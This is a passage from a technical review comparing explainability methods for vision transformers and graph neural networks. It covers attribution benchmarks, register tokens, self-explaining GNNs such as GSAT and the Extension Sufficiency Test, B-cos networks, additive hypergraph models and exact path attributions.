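In *HiLRP*, Nishankar and colleagues added their own method and two more networks, the CNN ConvNeXt-B and the transformer DeiT-B, to the comparison. HiLRP scored 0.97 in the Pointing Game on EfficientViT-B2, compared with 0.55 for Grad-CAM, but on ViT-B it scored 0.70 and Grad-CAM 0.93. Across the eight networks that use attention, HiLRP averaged 0.91, AttnLRP 0.88 and Grad-CAM 0.87.

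The developers also claim that HiLRP's scores vary least between architectures, but their table contradicts this. HiLRP's scores ranged from 0.70 to 0.98, while LIME's ranged from 0.80 to 0.90 on the same eight networks.

This comparison doesn't independently confirm the benchmark either, because the two papers share most of their results. For 11 of the 13 methods that appear in both papers, the Pointing Game scores match to two decimal places on every shared network. Yet the benchmark reports using 1,000 images and the same colour normalisation for every network, while *HiLRP* reports using 100 images for its full comparison and each network's own normalisation. *HiLRP* also warns that the wrong normalisation can severely reduce a network's accuracy and make its attributions invalid. The two set-ups are very unlikely to produce the same scores. Until the researchers explain the match, small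 differences in either table deserve little trust.

*HiLRP* also includes a test that doesn't depend on the object's location. Nishankar and colleagues divided each of 50 images into segments, estimated each segment's Shapley value by sampling, and correlated these values with each method's scores.

| Method | Swin-T | PVT-v2 | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiLRP | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.08 |
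| SmoothGrad | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

Each correlation has a margin of error of about 0.06, and the developers consider HiLRP's lead over Grad-CAM statistically clear only on EfficientViT-B2. The lead on that model is the best evidence that Grad-CAM fails on linear attention, because a poor Pointing Game score alone could mean that the model was using the background.

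### Birds with removable parts

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) uses 50,500 computer-generated images of birds so that parts can be removed without causing distribution shift. Each of the 50 species has its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. To remove the beak, the software draws the same scene again without one. The training images also include birds with missing parts, so these birds aren't new to the model. If several species share the remaining parts, the model learns to give those species equal probability.

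In one test, the researchers removed each part in turn, recorded how far the class score fell, and compared the order of these drops with that of the attributions. Other tests involved keeping or removing all the parts an explanation marked as important, or checking whether the map changed when the explanation was for a different species.

Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of models and explanation methods. On ViT-B/16, attention rollout did well, and the relevance method that Chefer, Gur and Wolf developed before TransMM had the second-highest overall score of the 24. Grad-CAM and input×gradient seemed to work better on CNNs. The ranking of the methods changed from one network to another.

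Every method was relatively weak at ranking the parts, even when it found the right ones. Hesse and colleagues suggest that one score per part may be too simple a description of the model. Their test assumes that each part has a separate effect, so it handles redundant evidence badly, as SaCo does.

Rollout can do well here and still score only 0.64 in the Pointing Game because the two tests penalise different mistakes. The part-ranking test adds up the attribution within each part of the bird and ignores the background. In the Pointing Game, a single bright pixel in the background makes the whole map fail. The models and images also differ, and a network can learn the five bird parts much more easily than the contents of ImageNet.

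### Six scores on three networks

*A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, by Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, compares 11 methods using scores that don't need object outlines. It tests them on ResNet-50, ViT-Base with 32-pixel patches, and the image network of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. The last two networks have the same architecture but were trained differently.

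Four of the six scores measure how the model's output changes as pixels or regions are removed or restored in order of importance. The fifth, infidelity, compares the attributions with the model's response to random noise, and the sixth measures how much the attributions change when the image changes slightly. Kowsar and colleagues ranked the methods on each score and averaged the ranks, so 1 is best, 11 is worst and 6 is average.

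On 5,000 ImageNet images, Grad-CAM had the best average rank on ResNet-50 (2.67) and ViT-Base (2.17), although the paper's text gives 3.33 for ViT-Base. SmoothGrad was best on CLIP (2.83). Across all datasets, including medical images, SmoothGrad came first on ResNet-50, Grad-CAM on ViT-Base and occlusion on CLIP. The difference between ViT-Base and CLIP suggests that training affects which explanations work, even when the architecture is the same.

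SmoothGrad ranked first on ResNet-50 but near the bottom on ViT-Base. Kowsar and colleagues suggest that averaging over noisy images works badly with attention. But the architecture alone can't explain the drop, which came from the medical datasets. On ImageNet, SmoothGrad had the same average rank, 4.50, on both networks.

Average ranks can also hide conflicting results. On ViT-Base, Grad-CAM had the best insertion score (0.525), but its deletion score, where lower is better, was 0.138, about twice the 0.068 for a variant of integrated gradients. Its coarse maps include enough of the object to restore the prediction quickly, but they also include many areas the model doesn't need.

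One stability result looks like an error. Occlusion had a sensitivity of exactly zero on ResNet-50, which Kowsar and colleagues attribute to its fixed sliding window. A fixed window guarantees identical maps for identical images, but sensitivity compares maps of slightly different images. Nishankar and colleagues used a similar measure and got 0.94 for occlusion on ResNet-50.

Kowsar and colleagues, Hesse and colleagues, and the Nishankar benchmark all found that the best method depends on the network. The tests also partly agree that Grad-CAM does well on plain vision transformers. It was best at locating objects on ViT-B/16, ranked first on ViT-Base in Kowsar and colleagues' scores, and tied for first in Poolpol and colleagues' tests on breast MRI scans. *FunnyBirds* is an exception, possibly because it uses the name Grad-CAM for a different method. Hesse and colleagues cite Chefer, Gur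 and Wolf for Grad-CAM, so on the transformer they may have tested the version that weights an attention map by its gradient.

### Medical images

Kowsar and colleagues also used ten medical datasets, which they divided into five groups. The table shows the method with the best average rank for each group and network.

| Images | ResNet-50 | ViT-Base | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT scans | Saliency and Blur IG (4.83) | Grad-CAM (4.00) | Grad-CAM (4.22) |
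| Retina | SmoothGrad (2.33) | Grad-CAM (2.67) | Integrated gradients (4.08) |
| Microscopy | Saliency and SmoothGrad (4.17) | Grad-CAM (3.06) | Occlusion (4.44) |
| Skin | Guided backpropagation (4.17) | Guided backpropagation (3.83) | Occlusion (2.83) |
| Breast ultrasound | Saliency (3.83) | Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad (3.67) | Occlusion (4.00) |

On CT scans, Grad-CAM was the best explanation method on ViT-Base but the worst on ResNet-50, where its average rank was 7.78. A hospital that switched models but kept the same explanation method could therefore end up with one of the worse choices for its new model.

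Many of the other differences may be due to chance. The skin and ultrasound groups contain one dataset each, so every average there comes from six ranks. If those ranks were random and independent, the best of 11 methods would still have an average rank of about 4. Five of the six best averages in those two groups are between 3.67 and 4.17. Only occlusion on CLIP for skin images, at 2.83, is clearly better than that. Kowsar and colleagues nevertheless recommend a specific method for many combinations of model and image type.

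Their scores measure faithfulness and stability, not agreement with a doctor's markings. Poolpol and colleagues' removal tests on MRI scans don't measure that agreement either. If a chest X-ray model detects pneumonia by reading a hospital's label in the corner of the image, a faithful map will look wrong to a radiologist. To find such faults, a hospital needs to test faithfulness first and then ask a clinician whether the evidence makes medical sense.

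Kowsar and colleagues left out the two chest X-ray datasets because severe class imbalance made the models' predictions unusable. They also tested only correctly classified images, so the benchmark doesn't show how well the methods work when a prediction is wrong, which is when doctors may need explanations most.

### Background tokens that dominate attention maps

Some poor maps come from the way the transformer itself stores information. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found bright spots in attention maps over plain background, such as empty sky. In DINOv2, a large vision transformer trained without labels, about 2 per cent of the output tokens had vectors roughly ten times as long as the others. These high-norm tokens usually represented patches that looked like their neighbours. They appeared around layer 15 of 40, and only after about a third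 of training.

Darcet and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read information from individual tokens. A classifier could identify a patch's position from an ordinary token 41.7 per cent of the time, compared with 22.8 per cent for a high-norm token. High-norm tokens also contained less information about the patch's pixels but more about the whole image. On a dataset of aircraft types, a classifier given one high-norm token classified 79.1 per cent of images correctly, compared with 17.1 per cent for an ordinary token. The gap was much smaller on ImageNet, where the scores were 69.0 and 65.8 per cent. Darcet and colleagues conclude that the model reuses tokens from uninformative patches to store information about the whole image.

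If the class token gives a weight of 0.30 to one patch of sky and 0.02 to each of 35 patches showing a dog, a heatmap scaled to its brightest point shows the dog patches at only 7 per cent of the sky patch's brightness. The map correctly shows that the class token attended most to the sky token, but the information in that token may have come from the dog patches. Rollout gives the residual connection a fixed weight of one half, which probably attributes too much to the sky patch if its token has lost most of the information about that patch.

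Darcet and colleagues propose solving this by adding register tokens. Like the class token, these start from learned vectors and correspond to no part of the image. The model can store information in them and discards them at the end. In tests, one register was enough to remove the visible spots, though the main experiments used four. The very long output vectors disappeared from all three types of model they retrained, with little or no loss of performance. For DINOv2, ImageNet accuracy rose from 84.3 to 84.8 per cent.

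The researchers also gave the models' features to LOST, a method that finds objects without labels. Removing the high-norm tokens raised LOST's score on the VOC 2007 photographs from 35.3 to 55.4 with DINOv2 and from 11.7 to 27.1 with DeiT-III, which had learned from labelled images. With OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, the score fell from 38.8 to 37.1.

A later reproduction, *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026), confirmed that high-norm tokens, which have long vectors, tend to appear in uninformative areas in the largest DINOv2 model. It also found such tokens in small versions of DeiT-III and OpenCLIP. In the second-largest DINOv2 model, some bright spots in the attention map came from tokens with vectors of ordinary length, so checking vector length alone cannot rule out a misleading attention map.

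Registers have to be part of the model during training, so they don't help someone who needs to explain an existing model. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) presents an alternative that edits the activations of the neurons responsible for the high-norm tokens. This avoids retraining, but the resulting map describes the edited model and explains the original only if the edit leaves the computation behind the prediction largely unchanged.

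Cleaner attention maps aren't necessarily more faithful. If the class token now gives its weight of 0.30 to a register instead of the sky, a map of the patches leaves that weight out. The dog looks brighter, but the map still doesn't show which patches supplied the register's information. Unlike a map of the last layer's attention, relevance propagation can trace credit through a register back to the patches. Darcet and colleagues measured vector lengths, model performance and object discovery, so their results don't show whether registers make attributions more faithful.

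## Do networks built to explain themselves avoid these problems?

The methods so far explain a network after it has been trained to predict as well as possible. An alternative is to build the network so that the explanation is part of how it makes the prediction. Most graph networks of this kind select a subgraph and then predict from it. Others use restricted arithmetic so that their output splits into contributions from the inputs.

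### Selecting a subgraph, then predicting

A self-explaining GNN usually has an extractor $e$, which selects a subgraph, and a classifier $g$, which predicts from that subgraph:

$$f(G) = g(e(G))$$

Proponents call the explanation faithful by design because, they argue, the classifier receives only the selected subgraph, so nothing else can have affected its answer. Researchers also train the subgraph selector and the classifier together, so the classifier learns from partial graphs, which reduces distribution shift.

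Miao, Liu and Li (2022), in *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism*, introduced a well-known example called GSAT. Its extractor is a GNN that computes a vector for every node. For each edge, a small network turns the vectors of the two end nodes into a probability $p$. GSAT keeps the edge with that probability, drops it otherwise, and runs the same GNN on the resulting graph to predict the label. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss plus a multiple of a penalty, which adds up the following cost over all the edges:

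$$c(p) = p \ln(p/r) + (1-p) \ln\big((1-p)/(1-r)\big)$$

The user chooses $r$, which is 0.7 by default. At that setting, the penalty is zero for an edge with a probability of 0.7, 0.36 for an edge that GSAT always keeps, and 1.20 for one that it always drops. Training moves an edge's probability toward 0.7 if the edge doesn't help the prediction, and toward 1 if it helps enough to outweigh the penalty. To get an explanation, the user ranks the edges by probability and takes the top ones.

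The penalty limits how much information passes from the graph to the classifier. It doesn't limit the number of edges in the explanation or require them to be connected. The explanation can therefore include both nitro groups in a molecule where they are separate, whereas GNNExplainer would keep only the largest connected piece. But the argument for faithfulness is weaker, because edges outside the explanation still reach the classifier about 70 per cent of the time in training, and the classifier can learn from them.

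Miao and colleagues found that adding GSAT to a GNN did not consistently reduce its accuracy. With a Graph Isomorphism Network (GIN), a GNN in which each node sums its neighbours' vectors, accuracy rose from 95.7 to 96.2 per cent on graphs of handwritten digits and from 82.7 to 83.0 per cent on film reviews. On synthetic graphs whose background was misleadingly correlated with the label during training, it rose from 39.9 to 52.7 per cent. But with another type of GNN and a stronger misleading correlation, it fell from 61.4 to 57.0 per cent.

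GSAT also matched known explanations much better than post-hoc methods. On mutagenic molecules, its ranking of edges had an AUC of 0.996 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), while GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and GraphMask all scored between 0.60 and 0.63. This tests plausibility, and the post-hoc methods were explaining separately trained networks that may have relied on other parts of the molecule.

Miao and colleagues also claim a theoretical guarantee. They prove that if a subgraph determines the label, apart from random noise, and the label determines the subgraph, then selecting that subgraph is an optimal solution to the objective that GSAT approximates. This condition is strict. It fails if either an NO₂ group or an NH₂ group can make a molecule mutagenic, because the label doesn't determine which group is present. The proof also doesn't rule out other optimal solutions.

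### Explanations that only encode the answer

*GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) shows that a useless explanation can also be optimal. In its main example, each graph contains red and blue nodes, and the task is to decide whether blue nodes outnumber red ones. Every graph also contains one green and one violet node, which aren't connected to anything. Because they appear in every graph, they carry no information about the label.

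A self-explaining GNN can still solve the task perfectly while presenting only these two nodes as explanations. The extractor counts the red and blue nodes, then selects the violet node if there are more blue ones and the green node otherwise. The classifier outputs "more blue" when it receives the violet node and "not more blue" when it receives the green one. The explanation encodes an answer the extractor has already computed. Another network could use the opposite code, so the same explanation could stand for opposite answers in the two networks.

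The classifier depends only on the selected node, as the argument for faithfulness assumes. But that argument doesn't cover the extractor, which takes the whole graph as input. For the code to work, the extractor has to make the score of an isolated node depend on the colours of the other nodes. The networks that Azzolin and colleagues tested can do this, unlike plain message passing, because every layer also gives each node a sum over all the node vectors.

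Azzolin and colleagues prove that this kind of solution can achieve the lowest possible loss in GSAT and four other designs. They assume that the extractor gives each node one of only two scores and that a set of nodes, one for each class, appears in every graph. They do not prove that training will find such solutions.

The penalties can even favour them. In a version of GSAT that scores nodes, with $r = 0.7$, an explanation containing four red and five blue nodes has a penalty of 9 × 0.36, or about 3.2, while one containing only the green or violet node has a penalty of 0.36. The theorem of Miao and colleagues does not rule out the code either, because their objective reaches its maximum whenever the selection and the label determine each other, as they do with the green and violet nodes.

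### The Extension Sufficiency Test

To detect these explanations, Azzolin and colleagues propose the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST). It keeps the explanation $R$, adds back different parts of the graph, and looks for the largest change in the prediction:

$$\mathrm{EST}(R, G) = \max_{R \subseteq G' \subseteq G} d\big(g(e(G)),\, g(e(G'))\big)$$

Here $d$ measures the difference between two predictions. Trying every possible $G'$ would take too long, so the researchers tried 50 per explanation and rejected the explanation if any of them changed the predicted class.

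Suppose a graph has five red nodes and four blue ones, so the network answers "not more blue" and gives the green node as its explanation. Fidelity− keeps only the green node. With no red or blue nodes left, the answer is still "not more blue", so the explanation passes. Robust fidelity doesn't help either, because it removes edges and the answer depends on the numbers of red and blue nodes. EST can add back the violet node and two blue nodes, which changes the answer to "more blue", so the explanation fails.

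EST would also reject a single black edge as an explanation in the earlier star graph, which had five black edges and three blue ones, because adding back only the blue edges changes the answer. Like EST, OAR keeps the explanation and changes the rest of the graph, but it averages the results, while EST uses the worst case.

People who control the training can also plant misleading explanations. Azzolin and colleagues used networks of this kind to compare faithfulness scores. They allowed each score up to 50 changes per graph. The table shows the percentage of known-bad explanations that each score rejected for GSAT, so the ideal is 100.

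| Data | Fidelity+ | Fidelity− | Robust Fidelity− | EST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red and blue nodes | 15 | 12 | 11 | 49 |
| Handwritten digits | 38 | 65 | 99 | 100 |
| Molecules (MUTAG) | 5 | 21 | 70 | 94 |
| Film reviews | 19 | 51 | 14 | 62 |

Azzolin and colleagues found that EST did best on all four datasets, though a few other scores matched or slightly beat it in individual cases. EST still missed about half of the bad explanations for the red and blue nodes. With more attempts per explanation, its rejection rate rose to about 65 per cent in one test, so passing EST with a limited number of attempts doesn't prove that an explanation is sound.

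A score that rejected every explanation would get 100 in this table, so testing on networks that nobody had manipulated is more informative. For that test, Azzolin and colleagues trained three designs with their normal losses. SMGNN penalises large explanations directly, while DIR keeps a fixed share of the nodes. The next table shows the percentage of explanations that EST rejected.

| Data | GSAT | SMGNN | DIR |
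|---|---|---|---|
| Red and blue nodes | 59.3 | 86.8 | 70.2 |
| Handwritten digits | 2.4 | 99.5 | Not tested |
| Molecules (MUTAG) | 64.5 | 75.2 | Not tested |
| Film reviews | 0.0 | 4.3 | 49.5 |

The digits come from MNIST, and each image is turned into a graph of small regions called superpixels. SMGNN classified 86.8 per cent of them correctly but often highlighted the background, and EST rejected almost all of its explanations. GSAT was 94.7 per cent accurate and highlighted the digits. Its rankings matched the true digit regions well (AUC 0.83), while SMGNN's did worse than chance (0.43). EST's results on the digits therefore agree with this separate check.

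The results don't show how common the problem is in practice, because the researchers chose settings that encouraged small explanations. They reduced the share of nodes that DIR keeps to as little as 1 per cent. The molecule results also seem to depend on the setup. GSAT often highlighted single atoms here, but in Miao and colleagues' experiments it had found the NO₂ and NH₂ groups almost perfectly.

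Some of the rejections may also be false alarms, because adding back only part of a graph can cause distribution shift. Since EST uses the worst of 50 attempts, one misleading graph is enough to reject an explanation. Azzolin and colleagues accept this because they consider it safer to reject a good explanation than to trust a bad one.

EST has the opposite weakness when an explanation contains too much. If the explanation is the whole graph, it always passes because there is nothing to add back. GSAT got its rejection rate of 0.0 per cent on film reviews by presenting the entire graph as the explanation. As with fidelity, the score means little without the size of the explanations.

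Design changes haven't reliably prevented the problem. GSAT uses the same encoder for the extractor and the classifier, which some researchers have suggested would be enough, but it still produced misleading explanations on the red and blue graphs. Other researchers train a second predictor on the part of the graph left out of the explanation, to push useful information into the explanation. Azzolin and colleagues point out that DIR uses a similar idea and still highlighted punctuation in film reviews.

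### B-cos vision transformers

Instead of selecting part of the input, a network can use only operations that let us write its output as a sum of contributions. Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, do this by replacing the usual weighted sum $w \cdot x$ with

$$\text{B-cos}(x; w) = \hat{w} \cdot x \; |\cos(x, \hat{w})|^{B-1}$$

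Here $\hat{w}$ is the weight vector scaled to length 1, and the cosine measures how closely the input points in the same direction. If $B = 2$ and the input has length 1, a cosine of 0.9 gives an output of 0.81 and a cosine of 0.3 gives 0.09. A unit can reach its maximum output only if its weights line up with the input, so training pushes the weights to resemble the patterns that indicate each class.

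Each layer still multiplies its input by a matrix, although the matrix now depends on the input. Multiplying the matrices of all the layers gives a single matrix for the whole network:

$$f(x) = W(x)\, x$$

The contribution of pixel value $x_i$ to a class is $x_i$ times the entry in $W(x)$ for that pixel value and class. Attention fits this form because the attention weights can be part of $W(x)$. Böhle and colleagues remove the bias terms so that the contributions add up to the class score.

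They also encode each pixel as six numbers: the red, green and blue values, and 1 minus each of them. In the usual three-number encoding, a black pixel is all zeros and can't receive any credit. With six numbers, it becomes (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1) and can contribute to the prediction.

The loss of accuracy was small. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, a convolutional B-cos network scored 93.5 per cent with $B = 1$, 93.2 per cent with $B = 2$ and 92.4 per cent with $B = 2.5$. Larger values of $B$ gave maps that located objects better. On ImageNet, Böhle and colleagues report that accuracy was similar to that of conventional networks, including vision transformers, and that their strongest models scored above 80 per cent.

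Researchers tested B-cos explanations on grids of images from different classes, measuring how much of the positive attribution for a class fell on the right image. The explanations did better than post-hoc methods on every architecture they tried. For vision transformers, they ran the model on overlapping windows of the grid because the whole grid was too unlike the training images. The test is therefore weaker evidence of how well the explanations handle attention between distant parts of an image.

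The sum is exact for a convolutional B-cos network, but in a vision transformer the pixel contributions leave out the contribution of the position embeddings. Böhle and colleagues say this did not make the explanations less interpretable in their experiments, and they leave designing a transformer without these embeddings to future work.

A more basic problem is that $W(x)$ depends on the image, and the explanation doesn't show why the matrix has the values it does. Suppose a model computes $x_1 x_2$, where $x_1$ varies between images and $x_2$ is always 1. If we treat $x_1$ as part of the matrix, $x_2$ gets all the credit even though it is the same in every image. The contributions still add up to the output. In principle, a transformer could do something similar by attending to one of two unchanging background patches depending on the object, much like the code with green and violet nodes.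 Weight alignment may make this less likely, but conservation doesn't prevent it.

### Additive models for graphs and hypergraphs

A neural additive model is more restrictive. It passes each feature through its own small network and adds up the results, so plotting each network's output shows exactly how the prediction depends on that feature. Graph neural additive networks extend this to graphs by weighting each node's contribution according to its distance from the node they make a prediction about.

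Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Hypergraph Learning via Neural Additive Models*, adapt the idea to hypergraphs, in which one edge can join any number of nodes. A chemical reaction, for example, can be an edge that joins all the molecules involved. For predictions about nodes, their model, HGNAN, computes

$$z_i = \sum_j \sum_k a_{ij}\, w_k\, f_k(x_{jk})$$

where $f_k$ is the small network for feature $k$, $w_k$ is that feature's weight, and $a_{ij}$ is the weight of neighbour $j$ in the prediction for node $i$. The full model also combines several definitions of a neighbour. If a feature has a weighted response $w_k f_k$ of 2 at a neighbour with weight 0.75 and −4 at one with weight 0.25, the two contributions are 1.5 and −1.

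Additivity did little harm to accuracy in these tests. HGNAN had the best average rank of 11 methods on six node-classification datasets, although on Cora it scored 78.7 per cent and the best method scored 80.7. When the researchers replaced the separate feature networks with one ordinary network that could combine features freely, performance fell slightly on Cora and rose slightly on Pokec, a social network.

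The guarantee is weaker than the formula suggests, because another small network computes the neighbour weights $a_{ij}$ from the nodes' features. Feng, Zheng and colleagues store these weights after training, which makes the sum exactly additive, but the sum still doesn't account for a feature's influence on the weights. In one example, HGNAN gave non-zero weights to only 7 of a node's 52 neighbours. All seven belonged to the same class as the node, although only 15 of the 52 did. The model may therefore have done much of the classification when it computed the weights.

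The version for predicting edges avoids this problem. It replaces $a_{ij}$ with a learned function of the distance between two edges, so the features can affect the score only through the terms in the sum. On one network of chemical reactions in a cell, removing the contributions of all other reactions lowered the AUC by 7.17 points. Removing only the ten largest contributions to each prediction lowered it by 4.70 points, while removing ten at random did not change it.

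The model gives up the ability to represent some interactions in exchange for this stronger guarantee. If a prediction should be positive only when two features are both present, no sum of separate feature effects can reproduce that score exactly. HGNAN beat the other methods at predicting missing reactions, with AUCs of 0.90 to 0.91, but in the main comparison it also used chemical information that they lacked, so the result doesn't show that additive models lose no predictive performance on such tasks.

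Additive scores also don't have a unique zero point. We can add 1 to every response for "gives milk" and subtract 1 from every response for "has feathers" without changing any prediction. The difference in score between having and lacking a feature is meaningful, but the size of a single contribution depends partly on where training placed the zero. Feng, Zheng and colleagues allow for these shifts when they compare learned feature effects with known ones.

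HGNAN also needs a separate network for every feature, which makes it slow on data with very many features. Cora, for example, has 1,433 word features, so HGNAN would need 1,433 networks.

### Exact path attributions with a polynomial GNN

Integrated gradients can handle features that interact, unlike an additive model, but software normally only approximates the integral. *A Polynomial Architecture–Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann–Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, July 2026) presents APEX, a system that makes the calculation exact by changing the network.

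APEX uses a version of GIN called PolyGIN, which replaces the ReLU with

$$\sigma(z) = z + \theta z^2$$

where $\theta$ is learned. It also replaces normalisation with a learned scaling factor that doesn't depend on the input. Every other operation is linear, so the class score is a polynomial in the input features. Each block can double the degree of the polynomial, which is therefore at most $2^L$ after $L$ blocks. The gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input has a degree of at most $2^L - 1$.

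Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a standard numerical method, computes the integral of such a polynomial exactly from $2^{L-1}$ well-chosen points. For example, suppose a one-block network computes $x + x^2$, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. The gradient along the path is $1 + 2\alpha$, and its value at the midpoint is 2, which equals the change in the output. The four-block networks in the experiments needed only eight points for the attributions to add up to the change in the score, apart from rounding error.

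PolyGIN was nearly as accurate as an ordinary GIN over ten training runs.

| Data | GIN accuracy (%) | PolyGIN accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes (planted houses) | 97.29 | 96.43 |
| BBBP (molecules) | 89.90 | 89.85 |
| BACE (molecules) | 83.62 | 84.34 |
| Film reviews | 90.95 | 90.23 |
| Mutagenicity (molecules) | 81.78 | 80.98 |

The self-explaining network sometimes needed much longer training, such as 800 passes through the mutagenicity data instead of 100. Depth is also a problem because the number of evaluation points doubles with every block and repeated squaring can produce huge values. With $\theta = 1$ and no rescaling, an input of 10 grows to about 149 million after three blocks. Feng, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the scaling factors don't guarantee stability in very deep networks.

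APEX's guarantee covers the Aumann–Shapley values of the class score before the softmax, relative to a chosen baseline. These values integrate the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input, and they can differ from ordinary Shapley values. For $x_1 x_2^2$ at the input (1, 1), with a zero baseline, $x_1$ gets a third of the credit and $x_2$ gets two thirds, while ordinary Shapley values give each half. The experiments use a zero baseline, so a feature with a value of 0 still gets no credit. APEX also scores features and nodes but not edges.

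Feng, Yang and colleagues report better Fidelity+ and Fidelity− scores for APEX than for GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and integrated gradients with 50 points. APEX's exactness is unlikely to explain a large lead over integrated gradients, because on the same PolyGIN both methods compute the same integral, and 50 points should usually leave only a small error. If they ran integrated gradients on an ordinary GIN instead, the comparison also reflects differences between the two networks.

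The method doesn't work for networks with ReLU units or softmax attention, which rules out standard vision transformers and graph attention networks.
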